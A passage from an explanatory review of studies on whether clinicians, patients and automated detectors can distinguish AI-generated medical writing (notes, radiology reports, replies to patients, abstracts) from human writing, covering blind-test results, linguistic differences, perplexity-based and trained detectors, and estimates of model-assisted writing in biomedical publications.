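Advisory Board reported that Nayak expected physicians to be even worse at spotting notes written by GPT-4. Later studies suggest that how people prepare a model before the test can matter as much as which model they use.

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) tested how the prompt affects invented case descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The full method built each description around a cognitive formulation, a psychologist's account of the thoughts and habits that keep a patient's problem going. A hundred clinicians who had treated such patients judged 77.8% of the descriptions from a simple prompt to be AI-written, but only 14.7% of those from the full method. With the full method, they attributed none of the descriptions by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to AI, compared with 28%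 to 31% for smaller open-weight models. These figures are rates of suspicion, so judging how low 14.7% is would require knowing how often the same clinicians would suspect a colleague's description.

Editing can have a similar effect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, trained an open-weight Qwen model to write reports on scans of the liver and gallbladder. Radiologists were 85% accurate at identifying whether a person or the model had written a report when the model's reports were unedited. Their accuracy fell to 46%, with an interval of 30% to 62%, when a person had spent a little over a minute editing each one. The abstract's claim that the model's reports were indistinguishable from expert-written ones was true only of the edited reports, which were partly a person's work. Hospitals that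 expect a radiologist to correct every AI draft will mostly produce edited reports.

A study's criterion for success can also make generated reports seem harder to identify than they are. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 experienced clinicians each compared five published case reports on rare diseases with generated versions. Most got three or fewer pairs right, which the study counted as failing to distinguish the reports consistently. But a clinician who could pick the generated report 65% of the time would still fail that criterion 57% of the time, so most clinicians could fail even if they were able to tell the reports apart more often than chance.

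The results in *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026) are easier to interpret because half the texts were written by humans and half by Microsoft's model Phi-4. Four physicians and five medical students each judged 100 reports in English and French and were right 60% of the time. That score would have been almost impossible by chance if all 900 judgments had been independent, but the researchers' analysis, which accounted for repeated judgments by the same person, gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.04). A classifier they trained on similar texts was 98% accurate. They also note that their human texts, mainly published case reports, were more polished than hospital notes. Real notes are full of shorthand and clipped sentences, so fluent AI text might be easier to notice among them.

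### Notes that read as well but contain less

A generated note may be worse than a physician's even when readers can't identify its author. For *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026), Camathias, Papp and colleagues recorded 20 consultations with young people who had knee problems. GPT-4o wrote a history from the transcript of each recording, and the surgeon wrote one after each consultation. Unlike Nayak's physicians, the three specialists who graded the histories first listened to the recordings. They gave GPT-4o's and the surgeon's histories the same average score for style, 4.7 out of 6. For the description of the accident, they gave the surgeon 5.6 and GPT-4o 4.7, and they noted missing details of the accident in 35% of their evaluations of GPT-4o's histories.

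The surgeon was the study's lead author and had seen the patients, while GPT-4o had only a transcript. The transcription software converted Swiss German speech into standard German, which may have lost information. Even so, the equal marks for style suggest that grades for organization and succinctness do not always reflect gaps in the content.

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, are now used in clinics. Evaluations have focused on the quality of the notes, with mixed results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service. The scribe averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians 34.6, mostly because the scribe's notes were more thorough and better organized. The clinicians scored slightly higher for accuracy. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, physician-written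 notes scored modestly higher on average. These scores don't measure how often a colleague would recognize a scribe's note.

### Which readers do best

Medical seniority made little difference in these tests. In Chen's study, board-certified ophthalmologists were right 75.6% of the time, and those who had not yet passed their board examinations were right 79.2% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' study, trainee radiologists did somewhat better than experts when they had only the text (68% against 56%) and somewhat worse when they also had the images (64% against 69%), but neither difference was statistically significant. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows couldn't distinguish AI-written personal statements from applicants' own.

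Comparisons between specialties are harder to interpret. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026), five readers judged whether a radiologist or GPT-4o had written each of 125 Italian reports on scans of the lower spine. Radiologists wrote 104 of them and GPT-4o wrote 21. Overall accuracy again depends heavily on this mix, so the last column of the table averages each reader's accuracy on GPT-4o's reports and on radiologists' reports. Guessing gives 50% on that measure whatever the mix.

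| Reader | GPT-4o reports caught (of 21) | Radiologists' reports wrongly flagged (of 104) | Overall accuracy | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology resident 2 | 14 | 0 | 94.4% | 83% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 19 | 25 | 78.4% | 83% |
| Board-certified radiologist | 14 | 8 | 88.0% | 79% |
| General practitioner | 17 | 39 | 65.6% | 72% |
| Radiology resident 1 | 3 | 25 | 65.6% | 45% |
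| Answering "radiologist" every time | 0 | 0 | 83.2% | 50% |

Three of the five readers had lower overall accuracy than someone who labelled every report as human-written would have had. The two residents had similar training, but on the fairer measure one tied with the orthopaedic surgeon for the top score and the other scored lowest. The general practitioner and the first resident had the same overall accuracy, although one identified 17 of GPT-4o's reports and the other only 3. The radiologist's score may be too high, because the paper lists the radiologist among the people who wrote the scenarios for GPT-4o's reports.

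Specialists may be better at noticing differences in quality. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had radiologists and oncologists compare versions of the conclusions of 200 cancer scan reports without knowing who or what had written them. The radiologists clearly preferred other versions to those by a general-purpose model, while the oncologists had no significant preference. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, which sells software for writing such conclusions, and the study also tested a custom model, which did well. Preferring one text to another is also a different task from identifying who wrote it.

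Experience writing with chatbots seems to help much more than medical seniority, although the best evidence comes from outside medicine. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to distinguish newspaper and magazine articles from GPT-4o versions with the same titles. Four people who didn't write with chatbots caught 57% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five frequent users caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with so few people, because the researchers found one very accurate reader in their first group and then recruited four more with similar habits, all of whom also did well.

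The frequent users knew which words and phrases models overuse, whereas the others tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles, half written by people and half by three models. However, one of the five identified only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, after relying too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author.

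Doru and colleagues found no clear benefit from earlier ChatGPT experience among experts who judged medical students' essays, but they ran the test in mid-2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Radiology reports and patient histories also follow fixed formats, which leave less room for the vocabulary and phrasing that Russell's frequent users relied on.

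## Replies to patients: can readers tell a chatbot from a clinician

In early 2023, several American health systems, including University of California San Diego Health, announced trials in which GPT would draft answers to patients' messages in online portals. This made it a practical question whether patients can recognize a chatbot's reply. Physicians who judge a colleague's notes have read thousands like them, but patients have much less to compare a reply with and usually can't check the advice.

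Experiments with replies to patients have measured which reply readers prefer, whether they trust it, and whether they can tell if a chatbot or a clinician wrote it. A good score on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good score on the others. A patient may like a reply while knowing that a chatbot wrote it, or may trust a reply only because a doctor seems to have written it.

### Ten exchanges from a health record

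*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) used ten exchanges, taken from an electronic health record, between patients and one of the three researchers. On 19 January 2023 the researchers gave the patients' questions to ChatGPT, which was then running the 9 January version of GPT-3.5.

The researchers first removed three clues to who had written each reply. To limit ChatGPT's wordiness, they asked it for about as many words as the clinician had used. They deleted its advice to consult the patient's health care provider, which would look odd in a message from that provider and which later models gave less often. They also corrected the clinician's typos, which would have suggested a human writer. They didn't check either set of replies for accuracy, because they wanted participants to read them as patients would.

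One published pair of replies illustrates the differences that remained. A patient with prediabetes had asked how to lower their blood sugar. The clinician's reply, about 130 words long, suggested less bread, pasta and rice and mentioned group classes at the YMCA. It reads as if it was typed quickly, with three of its six sentences ending in "as well". ChatGPT's reply, about 150 words long, began by restating the question and ended by recommending that the patient see a dietitian.

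The researchers surveyed a sample of American adults chosen to resemble the population and kept 392 after excluding those who had rushed. Each participant saw all ten questions, each with one reply, and knew that the clinician had written five of the replies and a chatbot the other five. Participants earned $2, plus up to $3 for correct answers.

The participants correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the clinician's, so they wrongly attributed 34.9% of the clinician's replies to the chatbot. Nov and colleagues called the two "weakly distinguishable". At these rates, if a chatbot wrote one in ten of a clinic's replies, patients who attributed a reply to the chatbot would be right only 17% of the time.

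Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% across the ten questions. With 392 answers per question, chance would account for only about five points either way, so some replies were much easier to identify than others. A spread that wide suggests a margin of error of roughly eight points when the average accuracy is applied to other questions of the same kind. All the human replies came from one clinician, so a participant who noticed two styles could have sorted the ten replies into two groups, which a patient who receives a single message cannot do.

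After the test, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they could trust a health chatbot with various tasks:

| Task | Average trust | Share answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, insurance and medication requests | 3.94 | 80% |
| Advice on preventive care, such as vaccines | 3.52 | 63% |
| Diagnostic advice about symptoms | 2.90 | 39% |
| Treatment advice | 2.89 | 38% |

Participants trusted chatbots less as the medical stakes rose, and their trust was unrelated to how well they had identified the replies. But the trust questions were about chatbots in general, so they don't show whether participants distrusted the replies they had just read, including the ones they had mistaken for a clinician's.

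### The staff of a Danish diabetes centre

Hulman, Dollerup and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test from 23 to 27 January 2023 among the employees of Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus. They posted the results on medRxiv in February and published them in August as *ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes*. Of 311 employees, 183 took part, and 107 of those had cared for people with diabetes. The survey had ten questions in Danish on the causes, complications and treatment of diabetes and on diet and exercise. Each question came with two answers, and participants had to pick the one ChatGPT had written.

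The researchers took most of the human answers from the website of the Danish Diabetes Association, a patient organization. To make ChatGPT's answers comparable, they showed it three sample answers and asked for 45 to 65 words, but its answers still averaged 70. They then cut the end of seven answers, which recommended seeing a professional, and the opening sentence of three, which repeated the question. This brought the average down to 56 words, four more than the human average. They also corrected four grammatical mistakes.

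The staff picked ChatGPT's answer 59.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.0% to 62.0%). This contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that staff would do no better than guessing, which they had defined in advance as a rate of at most 55%. The performance was still weak, since under the usual statistical model of such judgements, readers as good as Nov's would be right about 71% of the time when choosing between two texts. The diabetes staff did worse despite their specialist knowledge, possibly because edited website text resembles ChatGPT's writing more than a busy clinician's message does.

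The 35 employees who had used ChatGPT were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the others, and the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and patient contact. Staff who had cared for patients scored 61.2% and the rest 57.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hulman and colleagues concluded that staff may have recognized ChatGPT more by its wording than by its medical content. They noted that in the question staff got right most often (74%), ChatGPT had used the word "libido", which is rare in Danish medical writing.

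The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems that language mattered more than content. Earlier ChatGPT users had an advantage of about 10 percentage points (approximate interval 4 to 16), and people with patient contact had one of about 4 points (−1 to 9), so clinical experience may have helped nearly as much. Patient contact is also a rough measure of medical knowledge among people who all work at a diabetes centre. The answers also contained clues for an expert. ChatGPT described gestational diabetes as a form of type 2 diabetes and reversed the effect of exercise intensity on blood sugar in type 1 diabetes. In the summary of their February preprint, Hulman and colleagues wrote that the results suggested a bigger role for language than content. They left that claim out of the journal abstract, and in the discussion they wrote that the results "may suggest" it.

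### When length and tone stay as they are

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) did not adjust the length or tone of ChatGPT's replies, and asked only which reply was better. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer strangers' questions. ChatGPT answered the same questions on 22 and 23 December 2022, using the same version that generated Gao's abstracts. For each question, three clinicians compared the physician's reply with ChatGPT's side by side, without being told which was which.

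The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the signs that called for urgent care and ended with reassurance. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply. They also all preferred its reply to a question about a head injury, although the physician's reply had a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33).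 ChatGPT's reply scored higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that raters might have mistaken length for empathy. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when they looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. But replies in that quarter were as short as about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the preference would remain if the lengths were equal.

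Length and politeness can also unblind the raters. The researchers had deleted statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but a rater who sees two terse sentences next to several sympathetic paragraphs can guess which came from the chatbot, and their opinion of chatbots can then raise or lower the rating. The raters were co-authors of the study, and Ayers and colleagues didn't ask them to guess who wrote each reply, so we can't check whether the blinding worked.

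Other researchers removed the same kind of statement. For *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), they also told GPT-4 to write as if it were a physician. For *MedBot vs RealDoc* (2025), they dropped four answers in which another model, BioMistral 7B, identified itself as an AI. These steps do not address the length or tone of the answers.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, did check whether such blinding works. They used 70 questions about drug treatment that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered the same questions in German. Its answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's. The researchers deleted revealing statements, as Ayers and colleagues had, but three raters, all co-authors, still recognized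 ChatGPT's answers in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases.

Unlike Ayers's raters, the raters in this study preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. The most experienced rater found false information in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and 12 of the physicians'. In one, ChatGPT called Actrapid, an insulin, a painkiller. Raters could have recognized ChatGPT by such mistakes as easily as they did by the length of its answers. Raters who know which answer is the chatbot's may also search it harder for errors, so the size of the physicians' lead is uncertain. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that Ayers's raters didn't know which answers were the chatbot's.

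Shorter replies are not necessarily harder to recognize. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) told the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo to write compassionate replies, preferably under 150 characters, and showed 49 primary care clinicians ten of its replies and ten real ones. The clinicians recognized 73% of GPT's replies but also attributed half of the real ones to GPT. They rated GPT's replies 3.57 out of 5 for empathy and the real ones 3.07. Their ratings for medical accuracy did not differ significantly. So length can't be the only reason readers find chatbots more empathetic, at least when the prompt asks for compassion.

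### What readers believe about the author

A reader's rating may depend on the text, on who they think wrote it, or on both. To separate these effects, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of Ayers's questions with both replies. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply. The researchers told them at random that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, regardless of who had. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

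| Real author | Author named to the reader | Empathy | Trust | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 | 3.10 |

Switching from the physician's text to ChatGPT's raised empathy ratings by about 1.0 point and trust ratings by about 0.8. Switching the named author from chatbot to physician raised empathy ratings by about 0.3 and trust ratings by about 0.4. People therefore preferred and trusted ChatGPT's text even when they knew its source, and they trusted it more when they thought a physician had written it. A hospital that tells patients it uses AI should expect somewhat lower ratings for the same message, but Ruben and colleagues consider telling them an ethical duty.

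Research assistants who didn't know chatbots were involved also scored the wording on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians' replies seemed much more rushed (2.42, against 1.11 for ChatGPT's), while ChatGPT's acknowledged the patient's feelings more (1.81 against 1.19). The physicians' replies are a weak standard for comparison, though, because physicians who answer strangers on Reddit in their spare time may write quite differently to their own patients, as Ruben and colleagues point out.

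Readers' trust in medical advice is more worrying if they also trust inaccurate advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer patients. Four physicians sorted a language model's answers into high and low accuracy. The doctors' and the model's answers were similar in length, averaging 40 to 47 words.

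In the first experiment, 98 adults correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate AI answers. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Another group, who didn't know the sources, trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

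One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model answered that the operation might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A patient who doesn't know that subcutaneous emphysema differs from the lung disease emphysema has no reason to doubt the model's answer, and learning that a machine wrote it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

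### Tests with newer models

GPT-4 was harder to recognize in a test of replies to couples in therapy. For *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short scenes in which one partner says something difficult, and had 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, reply as a couple therapist would. GPT-4 replied to the same scenes, with a long prompt that explained what makes therapy effective. The professionals voted for the best human replies, and the researchers chose the best of GPT-4's. In March 2024, 830 American adults read one reply to each scene and guessed whether a professional or GPT-4 had written it.

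The table compares this result with the other tests in which readers judged one reply at a time.

| Study | Readers | Model | Chatbot replies recognized | Human replies attributed to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov and colleagues | 392 adults | GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 34.9% |
| Kaur and colleagues | 49 clinicians | GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 50% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 98 adults | Not named | 53% (accurate), 50% (inaccurate) | 50% |
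| Hatch and colleagues | 830 adults | GPT-4 | 51.2% | 43.9% |

Hatch's readers did only slightly better than guessing, although GPT-4's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. A long reply may look suspicious only when readers can compare it with a short one, and these readers never saw two replies to the same scene. Possible reasons for the drop from Nov's 65% are that the model was newer, that few people know how a couple therapist writes, and that the therapists knew they were competing with ChatGPT and had a month to compose their replies.

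Readers rated GPT-4's replies 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35 for qualities such as empathy and understanding. The gap was much larger between replies they attributed to a therapist (29.5) and those they attributed to ChatGPT (23.8). Hatch and colleagues interpret this as a bias against ChatGPT, but the readers made these attributions themselves, and they may have attributed a reply to ChatGPT because they found it cold. In Ruben's experiment, which assigned the named author at random, the named author had a smaller effect than the text itself.

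*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) had assessors judge replies to health questions from Reddit, written by two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by people whom the forum had tagged as physicians. The physicians' replies drew significantly more negative ratings in every category except the use of references. GPT-5 did less well than Gemini on empathy, so newer models don't necessarily write the sympathetic replies that Ayers's raters liked. As in Ayers's study, the human replies came from a public forum, which weakens the comparison. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, found that most studies had people evaluate AI replies in experiments rather than in real exchanges with patients, and that none followed patients over repeated exchanges.

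## Word choice and sentence structure: what separates generated reports from real ones

Readers in the blind tests often called ChatGPT's writing generic or repetitive, but their remarks don't show how often any feature occurs in human and generated text. Liao and colleagues counted such features in two sets of texts they had collected for their detector, one of medical abstracts on five groups of diseases and one of radiology reports. Each set had 2,200 texts by humans and 8,800 by ChatGPT (then a GPT-3.5 model). The human-written radiology reports came from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized hospital records.

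ChatGPT wrote its texts as continuations of real ones. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the wording of the prompts in *Differentiate ChatGPT-generated and Human-written Medical Texts*, the April preprint of the study. The prompt for abstracts began with a worked example: the opening of a real abstract, the instruction "Please continue to write a medical abstract with about" a given number of words, and the rest of that abstract. The prompt then gave the opening of another real abstract and the same instruction, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The prompt for radiology reports had the same form. In the final study, the researchers ran each of two prompts twice on all 2,200 openings, producing 8,800 texts.

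Having ChatGPT continue the opening of a real text keeps the two versions similar in subject and format, so differences in style are easier to see. But ChatGPT had no access to the scan or study behind the text. If an opening mentioned a follow-up scan of a lung nodule, the radiologist could report the nodule's size, while ChatGPT had to invent a size or leave it out.

### Vocabulary, numbers and the word "no"

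The table gives the main counts. The percentages are shares of all words.

| Feature | Abstracts, human | Abstracts, ChatGPT | Reports, human | Reports, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words in the whole set | 22,889 | 15,782 | 11,095 | 7,733 |
| Numerals | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Adverbs | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Determiners ("the", "this", "no") | 8.8% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
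| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") | 3.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Average words per sentence | 16.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

ChatGPT used about 30% fewer different words than the human authors in both sets. The counts probably understate the difference, because there were four times as many generated texts and a larger collection normally contains more different words. Liao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT tends to describe common situations in common words. The missing words could be names of rare diseases or exact terms for a lesion's shape. They could also be typing errors and local abbreviations, which each count as another word, so a smaller vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean less information.

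The difference in numerals matters more directly. Real abstracts average 4.9 numerals and generated ones 2.8, while real radiology reports average 1.9 and generated ones 1.0. An oncologist who reads that a nodule measures 8 mm can check whether it has grown since the last scan, which "a small nodule" doesn't allow. Part of the gap comes from the task, which gave ChatGPT no measurements to report. In Hack's test, GPT-5.5 had the text of real studies and used more numbers than the human authors did.

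The extra determiners in the generated radiology reports are probably instances of "no", which word-labelling software of the kind Liao and colleagues used counts as a determiner. When the researchers analysed the grammatical links between words, they put negations in a separate category. The remaining determiners were about equally common in real and generated reports (6.4% and 6.6% of links), but negations made up 1.4% of links in the real reports (1.9 per report) and 2.4% in the generated ones (3.3 per report). Liao and colleagues had interpreted the extra determiners and conjunctions as signs of a clear, logical structure.

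The generated reports also had more passive verbs, so a typical sentence may have resembled "No fracture or dislocation was identified", which has a negation, a conjunction and a passive verb. Clinicians use such sentences to rule out a diagnosis, but ChatGPT wrote them without being given an image.

Real reports contained about twice the share of modal verbs such as "may" and "could" as generated ones (0.37% against 0.19%), and more comparative adjectives such as "larger" (0.53% against 0.30%). Radiologists often need modal verbs to say how certain a finding is and comparatives to relate a scan to an earlier one, so both differences may affect treatment.

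Average sentence length hardly differed, but human sentences varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 10.5 words in the abstracts, compared with 8.3 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also tended to keep related words closer together. In "The mass in the left lung has grown", the subject "mass" is six words from the verb "grown", while in "The left lung mass has grown" it is two words away. In the abstracts, this distance averaged 3.9 words for human authors and 3.0 for ChatGPT. Shorter distances usually make a sentence easier to follow, which fits the experts' remarks about smooth text.

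A program that rates the tone of a text classed 20.2% of the generated abstracts as positive, compared with 8.2% of the real ones. It was trained on Twitter posts, so its ratings of medical prose deserve some caution. Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, found a similar tendency in Portuguese news articles. Models from three developers (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3) all used more than twice as many words for positive emotions as human writers did in factual news. GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than the human writers' in factual news, while Llama's was narrower, so a narrow vocabulary is not a reliable sign of machine writing in general.

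### Perplexity

Perplexity combines a language model's predictions for every word in a text into one number. If the text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th word the probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns the four words of "Heart size is normal" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms add up to −4.16, the average is −1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.8. The model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Now replace "normal" with a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, perhaps "globular". The perplexity rises to 6.3, so a single unexpected word has more than doubled it. (Real models work on tokens, but the calculation is the same.)

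Liao and colleagues calculated perplexity with BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical literature. ChatGPT's texts had clearly lower perplexity than the human texts in both sets, and the human texts varied more. One would expect this because ChatGPT builds sentences out of likely words, and another language model usually assigns high probability to the same words.

Unexpected words are often the ones that matter to a clinician, because they may describe what is unusual about the patient. But a report with predictable wording, and so low perplexity, can still be correct. Radiologists write many reports on healthy chests in nearly the same words.

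Predictable wording can also come from a tired physician. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) analyzed notes from 129,228 emergency visits from 2010 to 2012, long before ChatGPT. They trained a program to recognize notes by physicians who had worked at least five of the previous seven days, partly from how well GPT-2 could predict the text. The program was only modestly accurate (an AUROC of 0.60), but it also gave higher fatigue scores to notes from night shifts and from late in a busy shift. Fatigued physicians wrote more predictable notes. Predicted fatigue was 17% higher for notes written by language models than for real physicians' notes, so a detector that relies on perplexity could easily mistake a tired physician's notes for generated ones.

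### Four detectors

Liao and colleagues built four detectors and set aside 10% of the texts for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. The simplest detector used only perplexity. The researchers found the threshold that best separated human from generated texts in the 10% sample, then labelled every test text whose perplexity fell below it as ChatGPT's.

The other detectors learned from the words. A decision tree used up to four yes-or-no tests of word weights, such as whether the weight of "further" was above a certain value. A word's weight rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. XGBoost combined many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processed the words in order and in context. The researchers trained it further on their labelled examples.

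The table shows the F1 of each detector in the final study and in the preprint.

| Detector | Abstracts, final | Reports, final | Abstracts, preprint | Reports, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 84.7% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| Decision tree | 86.7% | 83.0% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| XGBoost | 95.7% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| BERT | 98.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.7% |

An uneven mix of human and generated texts probably didn't inflate the final scores, which are averages over four groups, one for each prompt and run. Each group paired the 2,200 human texts with the output of one run. The paper gives a total of 8,800 generated texts, so each run must have produced 2,200. A test set would then have held about 880 texts, half of them human, and BERT's accuracy of 98.2% on the abstracts corresponds to about 16 mistakes.

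The test texts closely resembled the training texts, which weakens the result. In each group, one model wrote all the generated texts from one prompt, and all the human texts came from one source. MIMIC-III covers a single hospital, so BERT may have learned to recognize that hospital's report layout. The words XGBoost used most on the radiology reports included "impression", "findings" and "conclusion", which are common headings. XGBoost might have classified another hospital's reports as machine-written if they used different headings.

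The scores changed between the two versions of the study. In the preprint, which used one prompt, the perplexity threshold did better on radiology reports than on abstracts, but in the final version it did better on abstracts. The human abstracts seem to have changed too, since the preprint reported 25,186 distinct words in them, so the prompt may not be the only cause. BERT's scores were much steadier, but the generated text in every version of the test came from the same ChatGPT family.

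Liao and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only ChatGPT, only English and only two kinds of text, and that GPT-4 had since appeared. They also did not test edited text, and Howard's test of mixed abstracts suggests that detectors lose much of their accuracy when people write part of the text. The obvious next step would have been to train BERT on reports from one model and hospital and test it on reports from others, including some generated reports that a radiologist had corrected. The F1 score above 95% shows that ChatGPT's unedited continuations differed consistently from these human texts, but not how well the detectors would work on a report of unknown origin.

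### Counting words in a whole literature

The words XGBoost relied on most to classify the abstracts included "findings", "potential" and "crucial". The list doesn't show whether a word suggests a human or a machine. For example, the radiology list includes "there", and phrases such as "there is" were more common in the human reports. But "findings", "potential" and "crucial" also stand out in a study that needed no ChatGPT texts.

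Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 listed in PubMed. They adapted the method used to measure excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it and extended the 2021 to 2022 trend to 2024. A word found in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 would have an expected share of 1.3% in 2024. If a word's use had been falling, they assumed it would stay level, which makes their estimates of excess use cautious.

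"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. For common words, the difference in percentage points is more informative, and it was 5.2 points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial". No word exceeded its expected share by even one point from 2013 to 2019. The COVID-19 pandemic produced large increases in words for its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 increases were almost all in style words. There were 379 of these style words, and two thirds were verbs.

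If abstracts with "potential" were 5.2 percentage points more common than expected, and only language models caused the increase, then a model had processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. To find a higher minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4%. The researchers used the average, 13.5%, as the lower bound for 2024, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. Some press reports cite 10%, a figure from the preprint *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), whose data ended in June 2024.

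The 13.5% estimate is a minimum because an abstract processed by a model may contain none of the chosen words. But it would be too high if many researchers had picked up the words from reading and used them without a model's help. Kobak and colleagues can't separate the two causes, though they expect people's own vocabulary to change much less and more slowly. The method also can't show whether a particular abstract was machine-written.

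The bound ranged from about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors who write in a second language may use models more often. Native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting words that models overuse, in which case the count underestimates their use of models.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Two members of the same group later tried to estimate the actual share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used about 1.2 million open-access papers, including the full texts. Let *β* be the share of papers written or edited with a model, and let *h* and *m* be the shares of human-only and model-assisted papers that contain a certain word. The share of all papers with the word is then

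*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*

and solving for *β* gives

*β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

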